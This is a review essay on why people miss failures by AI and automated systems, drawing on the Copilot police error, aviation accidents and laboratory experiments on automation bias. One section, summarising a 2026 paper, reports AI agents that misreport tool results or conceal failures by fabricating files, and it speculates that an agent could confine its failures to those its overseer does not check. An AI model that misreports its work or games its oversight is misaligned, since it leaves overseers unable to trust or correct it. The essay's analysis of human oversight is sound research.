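# Why people miss the failures of AI teammates, and how human standards shape the judgement of AI performance

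## What counts as an AI failure, and what it takes to notice one

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one autonomous agent, working interdependently. Psychologists and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined such teams in laboratories, simulators and workplaces. They have repeatedly found two problems: people often fail to notice when the agent goes wrong, and they judge what it can do and how bad its errors are by standards they learned from other people.

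West Midlands Police provided an example of the first problem in 2025, when it assessed the risk of disorder at a football match on 6 November between the Birmingham club Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Its intelligence cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot had generated the false claim, which helped to justify a ban on Maccabi's supporters, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had at first told MPs that the force did not use AI, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). He apologised in January 2026. In a letter quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, he explained that he and an assistant chief constable had both believed the match came from a Google search. The police inspectorate's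 interim letter to the Home Secretary, HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), followed the same month. In a passage quoted by Commsrisk, one interviewee calls the error "an AI hallucination".

This was a missed failure, meaning an AI error that a person could have noticed before it took effect but did not. Anyone who looked up the fixture would have found no record of it.

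Noticing an AI system's errors is separate from judging its performance. Someone can catch a silly mistake at once and wrongly conclude, as they might about a colleague, that the system is useless at everything. Someone can also know exactly how often a system errs and still miss every error it makes. The two affect each other, though, because people who think well of a system have less reason to check it.

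### Teammates and tools

In the police case, Copilot was closer to a tool than to a colleague, because somebody ran a search and used the answer. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee on military uses of AI, distinguishes teammates from tools by interdependence. The members of a team have a common goal and separate roles, and each depends on the others' work. A soldier relies on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of these is a teammate. Several people who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders are not a team either. According to the committee, an AI system can belong to a team only if it can do interdependent work with some autonomy.

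Other definitions are stricter. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature and found no consistent usage. One central list of criteria, by O'Neill and colleagues, requires a machine with high agency that communicates, conveys its intent, develops a shared mental model with the people (a common picture of the task) and works interdependently with them. Berretta and colleagues object that "autonomy" could refer to the person, the machine or the relationship, and that the list emphasises technical capability over mutual support. Such a demanding list is also less useful for studying failure, because it would exclude a system that conveys its intent badly just when its failures become hardest to notice. It works better to define an AI teammate more broadly, as an AI system with its own role in a shared task, on whose work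 the human members depend.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the word "teammate". He doubts that designers can deliver the perfect partner it suggests, expects users to be misled, and prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the person is in charge. The National Academies committee replied that the metaphor gives designers a goal, that soldiers already work with animals, and that members of a team need not be equals. Nobody should expect a search dog or a drone to search the way a person would. This reply settles what the word should mean, but Shneiderman was worried about what people take it to mean, which only experiments can show. The committee also conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of good teammates. The coding agents of 2026, which write a program on request and answer questions about it, fit the word better.

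### From an error to a response

Failure is generally understood as performance that does not meet a widely accepted standard or expectation, according to *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024). Some failures give an outward sign, such as an alarm, a crash or a failed test. A silent failure is an AI error that gives no such sign.

In the experiment described in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a coding agent gave participants incorrect code with either blatant defects, which made the supplied checks fail, or silent defects, which passed them. Participants could find the silent defects only by inspecting the code closely, reasoning about what the task required or running further tests of their own. Silent defects also arise when experimenters don't plant them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures among 1,030 valid runs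 in which AI agents repaired code, or about one run in six. The tasks came from two security-focused datasets, so this rate can't be generalized to everyday programming.

For a team to respond usefully to an AI's error, the error has to leave some trace. Somebody then has to see the trace, recognize it as a sign of an error, attribute the error to the AI, and act on it. A team can fail at any of these steps.

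People partly determine whether an error occurs, since they choose which tasks to hand over. Someone at West Midlands Police asked a factual question of a program that can make up its answers. The error may then leave no trace, as with the silent defects, or the automation may hide the trace. For example, a controller that compensates for a leak can keep the displayed reading normal while the leak grows.

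People may miss a failure even when it leaves a trace. According to *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), the main task of human factors is to make the interface show what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but still causes trouble. Other signals can also draw attention away from the trace. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor set off so many alarms and instrument errors that the pilots were already busy diagnosing them when the automation began to push the nose down.

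To notice a failure, a person must also understand what they see. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person who watches that sensor's signal from take-off. The signal indicates a stall, in which a wing loses lift, while the aircraft accelerates and climbs normally. A person who knows how aircraft behave would conclude that the sensor had broken. The pilots' instruments did not show the signal, so the crews could not reason this way. The police could see the false claim, but nothing in its wording marked it as false.

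In the Birmingham case, too, people did not at first attribute the error to AI. MPs were questioning Guildford about the non-existent match in December, weeks before he traced it to Copilot. People may also blame themselves for an AI's errors. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three took reconnaissance photographs from a simulated drone. One member, who was working for the experimenters, posed as an AI and made errors such as misunderstanding messages. Some participants said they must be at fault because they were new to the task and the AI should know better.

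The same experiment shows how the last step fails. When part of a display broke, the human members passed each other the missing information. When the supposed AI failed, only repeated pestering worked, and in many cases the teams knew something was wrong but gave up and moved on to the next target without the photograph. In other settings, the person has no means to act. For example, when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver has no quick way to override it, even though the car is designed to rely on the driver stepping in.

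### Three classes of automation failure

Most of the older evidence concerns automation, in which a machine performs a function that a person used to perform. The meaning of "failure" in this context is disputed. A narrow definition counts only breakdowns of the automation itself, while a broad one also includes every case in which the automation does not do what the human expects. Slides on the National Academies website list such cases alongside hardware and software faults. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argue that both definitions weaken the models researchers use to predict how people respond to failure. The narrow definition leaves out some of the worst accidents. The broad one counts the operator's misunderstanding as the failure, although that misunderstanding is often the response the model was supposed to predict.

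They propose three classes instead. An elementary failure is missing, degraded, inaccurate or spurious output from the automatic system itself, caused by a programming error, broken hardware, faulty control logic or loss of power. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, the aircraft's electronics mislabelled some data, and the system briefly misread the angle at which the wing met the air. Copilot's invented match is also an elementary failure.

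A systemic failure comes from how the parts of a system work together. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) uses the 737 MAX as an example. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down to prevent a stall whenever the measured angle of the wing to the air was above a threshold, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully in. Each push lasted 8.5 seconds and was repeated for as long as those conditions held. The software did what its designers intended, but when the sensor gave a false reading, this made the aircraft uncontrollable. Automatic systems can also work against each other, or keep operating as programmed without detecting a fault elsewhere in the plant.

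The third class is a breakdown of the interaction between human and automation. Skraaning and Jamieson's examples include automation whose activities are hidden from the operator, that blocks a critical action, or whose makers overstate its abilities. The car that brakes for nothing belongs in this class because the driver cannot take over quickly, whatever its cameras got wrong. They put errors by people and organisations, such as poor training, in a separate category.

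The replies to this scheme mostly concern where to draw the system's boundary. Cooke would include all the people and machines involved. She attributes the 737 MAX accident to both a failed sensor and Boeing's failure to draw attention to the new automation. She would also include the human slips that the scheme leaves out, since a misleading design or training that lags behind software updates can cause them. And she would measure how the whole system responds. In one simulated space mission, researchers tracked heart rates, vehicle locations and who was talking to whom, and looked for abrupt changes after an event such as an asteroid strike. This method can show that a team reorganised itself, but finding out whether anyone understood what had gone wrong still requires asking individuals or watching what they do.

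Chiou doubts that any single boundary will do, and asks whether evaluators, the courts or society at large should decide if a system has met expectations. The choice of label also affects who gets blamed. After an accident, investigators look to the developers if the label is "automation failure" and to the operator if it is "human performance challenges", while the organisation that knew of the problem may escape blame in both cases. Hospital monitors that each work to specification can together produce so many alarms that staff stop responding. Chiou would allow several labels for one event, so that everyone responsible has to take part in the same discussion.

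Van Paassen and colleagues take the operator's view, in which any loss of the automation's help is a failure of the automation, whichever component broke. Their test is whether people can still realistically control the outcome. They sort failures by mechanism into basic faults, design failures, coordination failures and systemic failures. They also held that the automation of 2024 could regulate and follow rules but could not reason from knowledge of the situation, so people had to do that reasoning. That division is less clear now that AI agents can plan and explain a repair to a program.

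Chiou is probably right that no taxonomy will end the argument, but the definition of failure does change how many missed failures are counted. Under the narrow definition, MCAS never failed, so the pilots had no automation failure to miss. A broad definition suits prevention because it includes the maker and the employer. A detection rate, the share of AI errors that the people checking the work notice, needs a tighter definition that requires an identifiable error and a person who could have seen it.

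### Why correct flags grow rare

Even when the error and the reviewer are both clearly defined, a detection rate doesn't show how often the reviewer flags correct outputs. Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. The base rate, or the share of outputs that are wrong, is 2%. A reviewer catches 12 of the errors (60%), which psychologists call hits, and overlooks the other 8, which they call misses. The reviewer also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 correct outputs (5%), and these are false alarms. Of the reviewer's 61 flags, 12 are right, or about one in five.

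Now let the system improve until only 2 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, and keep the reviewer exactly as good as before.

| Per 1,000 outputs, on average | 20 errors | 2 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 12 | 1.2 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 49 | 49.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 2.3% |
| Correct verdicts by the reviewer | 943 | 949.3 |
| Correct verdicts by someone who approves everything | 980 | 998 |

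Fewer errors get through, but only about one flag in 43 is now right. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When errors are rare, false alarms make up nearly all of the denominator, so the share falls almost in proportion to *p*. To get back to one right flag in five, the reviewer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

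The last two rows show a problem with scoring reviewers by accuracy, because the person who approves everything scores highest in both. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, checking is worthwhile only if catching an error prevents at least 4 times as much harm as a false alarm causes in the first of these rows, and about 42 times as much in the second. Checking is easily justified for a flight-control fault but not for a typing error in an internal memo. Someone who checks less as a system improves may therefore be behaving sensibly, and a missed error alone doesn't prove carelessness.

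Calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it is. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI output that is right. In the first case above, the 8 missed errors are overreliance if the reviewer accepts them, and the 49 false alarms are underreliance if the reviewer throws the work away. Good calibration does not guarantee good reliance, which depends on what people do with each output. A reviewer who correctly believes that 98% of the outputs are right still doesn't know which 20 are wrong. Chiou adds that matching trust to capability suits tasks in which a person monitors a machine for signals, but may fall short for more autonomous systems in open-ended settings. An agent may draft letters well and check contracts badly, for example, so a person can't match their trust to a single level of reliability.

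## Theories of why people miss failures in systems they supervise

Researchers have several explanations for why people miss failures in systems they supervise. They developed most of these for pilots and plant operators, decades before anyone supervised an AI agent. More than one may apply in a given case, but they attribute the missed failures to different causes, so an experimenter can look for results that fit one explanation but not another.

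### Lost practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators then have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, even though automation has removed the daily practice that made them able to do so.

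An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots in both directions. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a machine run the plant may control it like a beginner. After taking over, they can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control. They also take over just when the plant is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual to control.

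Knowledge also fades when people seldom use it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so they retain little from classroom teaching alone. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. She concluded that the most successful systems, where people rarely need to step in, may require the most spending on training.

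Bainbridge did not think an unskilled person could do the monitoring, partly because even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also argued that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That judgement is a poor test of the computer if the designers installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough.

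Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) go further than the half-hour limit, arguing in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible. It is unclear how far the half-hour limit applies to people supervising AI systems, because Bainbridge took it from studies of people watching for rare events, whereas someone reading an AI agent's long report has plenty to look at.

Bainbridge's theory would be doubtful if supervisors who had not done the work by hand for years caught and handled failures as well as people who still did it. The theory is stronger on taking over than on noticing, because supervisors might lose the skill to take over and still notice when something is wrong. Nobody at West Midlands Police needed a rare skill to look up a football fixture, for example. Losing skill is more likely to stop programmers from noticing failures, because judging code draws on much the same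 knowledge as writing it. But programmers usually have more time than a plant operator in an emergency, and Bainbridge noted that people who aren't under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

### Losing track of the situation

Even a skilled person can't step in without knowing what is going on. Bainbridge described operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used this time to build up predictions and decisions about the plant that they would need later and that a list of current readings could not replace.

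The engineer Mica Endsley calls this kind of knowledge situation awareness. Her definition, which the National Academies committee adopted, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. For example, a person supervising an AI agent that pays refunds might see that today's total is higher than usual (level 1), understand that the agent is paying some customers twice (level 2), and foresee that the account will be empty by Friday (level 3). A supervisor who stops at level 1 notices the unusual total but doesn't realize that the agent is failing.

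One theory is that automation lowers people's awareness by having them watch a task instead of doing it. People doing a task build up an understanding of it because they have to keep working out what is happening and what to do next. Those who only watch receive the same information but don't have to use it, and they may also get less feedback. Researchers call the resulting weakness the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

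Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count people as out of the loop if they decide whether a process needs intervention, watch for a critical event, or accept or reject a computer's actions. By this definition, an employee who approves an AI agent's proposals is out of the loop, although companies usually call that employee the "human in the loop".

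In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris reported an experiment in which an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field, automated a navigation task. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the system failed. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept, and the researchers thought it was most likely caused by the shift from active to passive processing. However, they measured how fast people made decisions after the failure, not whether people would have noticed a silent one.

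The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. That is a lot of support, but the count doesn't show how many studies found no such link. The reasoning can also become circular if researchers infer from a missed failure that someone lacked awareness, then use that lack of awareness to explain the miss. To avoid this, experimenters have to measure awareness before the failure, for instance by pausing a simulation and asking participants what is happening. The theory would be much weaker if people who answered well then missed as many failures as people who answered badly, or if spectators answered as well as participants.

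Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. A team therefore falls short when one member lacks information they need, even if another member has it. The committee believes an AI teammate makes such gaps more likely, because people and AI systems gather information from different sources and probably interpret it with different mental models.

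### Attention that goes elsewhere

People may miss a failure they have the skill and understanding to catch because their attention is elsewhere. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on two problems that researchers had usually treated separately. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability and the stakes warrant, as when a pilot stops looking at the autopilot's readings. Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the advice. For example, a doctor might accept a program's diagnosis that conflicts with the patient's chart.

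Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency (checking a system too little) and automation bias (relying too much on its advice) to attention. People with several tasks can't attend to all of them, so they focus on the ones that need them and look less at the one that seems to be running well. Usually nothing bad happens, so they learn to check even less often, a process known as learned carelessness. Similarly, once a machine has offered an answer, the question seems settled, and people give less attention to contrary evidence. They may even look directly at that evidence without taking it in, because they process only part of what is in front of them but think they have seen more.

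The review found complacency when people did several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice does little to remove it. If complacency came mainly from fading skill, as Bainbridge's theory might suggest, experts who were still in practice should have shown less of it.

Competition between tasks is the easiest part of this account to test. Experimenters can give some people nothing to do except supervise the automation. If those people miss as many failures as people with three other tasks, competition can't be the main cause. That result is plausible under a rival theory in Young and Stanton's *Attention and automation*, which proposes that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls, so someone with little to do has less attention available when a failure comes. Relieving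 a supervisor of other duties would help if Parasuraman and Manzey are right, but might do harm if Young and Stanton are.

Complacency and automation bias may share a cause or have separate ones. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested for each by making an aid fail in two ways after a long run of correct work. Incorrect advice tested for automation bias, and missing advice tested for complacency, because people had to notice the omission without prompting. If the same shortage of attention causes both, the same conditions should make both worse. If a change such as a heavier workload affected only one, that would suggest separate causes.

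The theory is harder to refute because people can look at evidence without taking it in. A missed failure then fits the theory whether or not the person looked at the evidence. Eye tracking can show whether they looked, but researchers have to state in advance which case the theory predicts.

### Rare errors

People also miss things because they don't expect to find them. In visual search experiments, people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and they miss it more often when few of the images contain one. This is called the prevalence effect, and it has two likely causes. People learn to give up sooner after many searches that turn up nothing. They also become more reluctant to call a doubtful object a target, because most doubtful objects have turned out to be harmless.

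The reluctance is partly reasonable. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total harm from mistakes should flag an output only when the evidence is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* × *A*/*M* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. Here *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *A* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a miss. If the two harms are equal, this threshold is 49 when 2% of outputs are wrong and 499 when 0.2% are, so the reviewer should require evidence about ten times as strong when errors are ten times rarer.

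In the earlier example, the reviewer of the improved system had to cut false alarms from 5% to about 0.5% while still catching 60% of the errors. A reviewer can't do that just by becoming more reluctant to flag outputs. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, treats the evidence from correct and from wrong outputs as two overlapping bell curves, with a cut-off above which the reviewer raises a flag. If the curves have equal spread, raising the cut-off enough to reduce false alarms to 0.5% also lowers the detection rate from 60% to about 25%. With 2 errors in 1,000 outputs, only about one flag in 11 is then right.

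If people caught the same share of errors whether errors were common or rare, that would count against the prevalence effect. If they miss more when errors are rare, their false alarms can help to show why. Reviewers who have become more reluctant to flag outputs should raise fewer false alarms as their misses rise. If their attention is drifting, they will miss more errors without becoming more accurate about the correct outputs. Reviewers who give up early should also spend less time on each output.

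An important difference between these searches and the review of AI work is that the reviewer may not know what to look for. A baggage screener knows roughly what a knife looks like, but a legal memo by an AI system could contain an invented case, a wrong date, a missing argument or a kind of error the reviewer hasn't thought of. The rarity of errors could matter even more in that situation, or it could matter less than not knowing what to look for.

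### When checking doesn't pay

Economists who study rational inattention start from the idea that attention takes effort and that people choose where to direct it. Someone may then miss a failure because checking was not worth the effort, whereas the theories above treat a missed failure as a lapse or a limitation.

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *h* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays only if

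*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check reveals 60% of errors, an error does 1,000 units of harm, and a check takes effort equivalent to 5 of those units. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a check prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12 units of harm, so it is worthwhile. If the system improves until only 0.5% are wrong, a check prevents an average of 3 units and is no longer worthwhile. The break-even error rate is 5/600, or one wrong output in 120.

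| Per 1,000 outputs, on average | 2% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 5 |
| Total cost without checking | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of checking everything | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Loss from errors that the checks miss | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Total cost with checking | 13,000 | 7,000 |

In the right-hand column, the person who checks nothing misses all 5 errors and still does better than the person who checks everything. (The sums leave out false alarms, which would make checking less attractive still.)

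This supports an objection that Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised in 2000. They write, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because a person who divides their attention as well as possible will still miss some failures. Many experiments have used missed failures as their evidence of complacency, so the objection affects much of the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

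The best reply is to count the checks and compare that number with how many the situation required. The definition of complacency above requires this comparison, since it refers to the system's actual reliability and the stakes. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* shows how to make such a comparison by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a simulated flight with several tasks, one of them automated. When applied to data from earlier experiments, the model gave a higher penalty to the monitoring of people whose automation was constant and highly reliable.

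However, people can monitor inefficiently without checking too rarely. In that model, the automation's reliability did not affect the best pattern of monitoring, whereas in the inequality it can determine whether people should check at all. The reply therefore works only if researchers can defend their standard of good monitoring, and who counts as a poor monitor may depend on that standard.

People can also check too little without being lazy, because they have to estimate the *p* in the inequality. They may do so badly if they assume that what is easy for a person is easy for an AI. Experience corrects such mistakes slowly. If 2% of outputs are wrong and a check catches 60% of errors, each check has a 1.2% chance of finding an error, and more than half of users would find none in their first 50 checks. If those users conclude that the system hardly ever fails and stop checking, they won't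 get the evidence that would correct them.

The person who does the checking may also not be the one who suffers the loss. Police staff saved a few minutes by not looking up the match between Maccabi and West Ham, but the ban shut out Maccabi's supporters. If the checker bears only 300 of the 1,000 loss, a check is worth 3.6 to them even at 2% errors, so they will skip it, which is rational for them but bad for everyone else. An employer who wants more checking would do better to change the incentives than to complain about attitudes.

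If people choose their checks this way, they should check more when the stakes rise or when checking takes less effort. A study would count heavily against the theory if it found that neither change made any difference, or that people still checked too little when they knew the error rate and the stakes and bore the whole loss themselves. The theory also explains little about cases where people check, look at the error and fail to see it. The accounts of attention and skill explain more about those cases, and they can also supply values for the inequality. Losing skill lowers *h*, and losing track of the situation raises *c*, because the person must work out what is happening before they can judge it.

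### How AI agents change the sum

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the older theories to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies. It doesn't use the inequality, but most of its argument amounts to saying that agents raise *c* and lower *h*.

Checking an agent's work takes more effort because the agent produces plans, reasoning, calls to other programs and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. The user has to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal, often by answering one request for approval after another. They may stop paying close attention to what they approve. To judge even a single request properly, the user has to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done.

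Checks also become less likely to reveal errors. Agents can invent tools that don't exist or misreport what a tool returned, and these mistakes carry over into later steps. Their stated reasoning may not reflect what produced their actions. Users take shortcuts too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, although code with silent defects can pass too.

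Suppose that these changes double the cost of a check to 10 and halve the chance of finding an error to 30%. With a 2% error rate, a check is then worth 6, which is less than it costs. But agents can also delete files, make payments and publish private data, which raises *L*. If *L* doubles to 2,000, the check is worth 12, which is more than it costs. The overseer may therefore have good reason to check actions with serious consequences, even though checking has become slow and unreliable.

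Mitchell and colleagues also claim that supervising agents damages the ability to supervise, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". This applies Bainbridge's theory to AI agents, where it has less support. They rely on studies of skill loss under other forms of automation and AI assistance, on developers' accounts of feeling bored and distant from their code, and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence shows whether people become worse at catching an agent's errors after months of supervising it.

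The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe is conjecture, and they call it "potential". In it, tired overseers approve plans quickly, and developers treat the approvals as a sign of success and train the system on them. The system then drifts towards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. Users tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them, which gives some support to one link, but the paper offers no evidence that the whole loop operates in any deployed agent. They also note that developers are moving towards training on feedback from AI systems. They see this as another reason not to rely on human feedback to correct models, but it would also weaken the loop, because fewer human approvals would enter the training.

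They also suggest that an agent could learn which kinds of failure its overseer is unlikely to check for and limit its failures to those. The research they cite shows agents concealing failures, for example by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results, but it doesn't show them adapting the concealment to a particular person's habits.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect supervising an agent to be harder, but it doesn't show whether people get better or worse at it with experience. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in an agent's work and follow the same overseers for months, with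 a comparison group that kept doing the work by hand.

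## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation and using AI advice

Experimenters have planted errors in the work of machines for more than thirty years, though usually in sessions of only an hour or two. One person monitors a machine or receives its advice, without knowing when it will err. Because the experimenters know where every error is, they can calculate a detection rate, which is seldom possible in a workplace. They can also run the same task without the machine, to find out whether people miss an event because it is hard to see or because they expect the machine to catch it.

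### Monitoring alongside other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Each person steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine caught only some of them, and the person had to catch the rest. For some people, the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught, stayed either low or high throughout. For the others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

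After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than the people whose routine varied in reliability. The varying routine's average reliability was between the two constant levels, so the number of failures probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Perhaps each change in reliability reminded people that the routine could fail.

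When monitoring the systems was people's only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This supports the theory that people miss failures because other tasks compete for their attention, and counts against Young and Stanton's proposal that a light workload shrinks attention. But the sessions lasted 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch a quiet display, so the result may not hold for someone whose only task is monitoring for a whole shift.

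### Errors of omission and commission

Everyone in that simulation had automation. To show that automation itself causes misses, researchers also have to test people without it on the same events. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did this in a study of 80 students published in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, the students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

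The eight flights, each a little over eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka calls it an omission error when someone misses an event because the aid did not announce it, and a commission error when someone follows the aid's instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was imperfect and told them that the gauges and map were always right, so the students had everything they needed to catch the aid's errors on the same screen.

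| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 unannounced events | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | n/a |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97% of them. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for students with the aid, but her averages work out at 59%.) The 97% is slightly inflated, because any button press counted as noticing these six events, whereas an ordinary event required the correct button. The same rule applied to both groups, so it can't explain a gap of 38 percentage points. The events were easy to see, and students missed them mainly because they had an aid.

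Commission errors were even more common. Students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. The experiment doesn't show whether they didn't check the gauges or checked them and believed the aid instead.

Students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of the events, but their average guess was 81%. They still relied on it to tell them when to act. Students who missed more events were more likely to say that the aid let them hand over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map.

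This experiment gives less support than the earlier simulation to the theory that attention moves to other tasks. If students with the aid had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than students without it, but the groups' tracking did not differ significantly. Students with the aid also found the work as difficult and reported as much effort as the others. They may have been looking at the aid's messages instead of the gauges, but the experimenters did not record where anyone looked.

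Overall, students with the aid got five more events right out of 100 than students without it. They got about 11 more of the ordinary events right, but about 6 fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. The aid would therefore do more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary one. That threshold is low for an aircraft, where a designer might install an alarm because missing a rare event could be disastrous.

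*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, a 2000 article in the trade magazine Aviation Today, treated the gap between the groups as a warning about modern cockpits. The experiment gives some reason for concern, but the students had only brief training on a simplified task and lacked professional pilots' habits of cross-checking.

### A second pair of eyes

Airliners have two pilots, and employers often respond to a missed error by adding another reviewer. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, only about 10% of events will be missed by both. To test whether a second person helps, Skitka's team had 144 students work on a similar task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs.

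Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

People often put in less effort in groups than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Skitka's co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems while they monitored the flight, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to speak up. A reviewer with no other duties might have helped more. Even so, Skitka's result is a reason to doubt any calculation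 that multiplies two people's miss rates when each knows that the other and a machine are also watching.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

These experiments compare working with and without a machine, or working with machines that have different patterns of reliability. Machines also differ in how much of the work they do, which researchers call the degree of automation. In a hospital, for example, one program might point out abnormal readings, another might also suggest a diagnosis, a third might recommend a treatment, and an automatic pump might deliver the drug.

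In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the claim that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

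They could not average the effect sizes because few of the studies reported them. Instead, they ranked the versions of the automation in each study by how much work it did, and ranked people's results with each version. They counted results that did not differ significantly as tied. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, Kendall's tau, which is +1 if results rise with every step up in automation, −1 if they fall with every step, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

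| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

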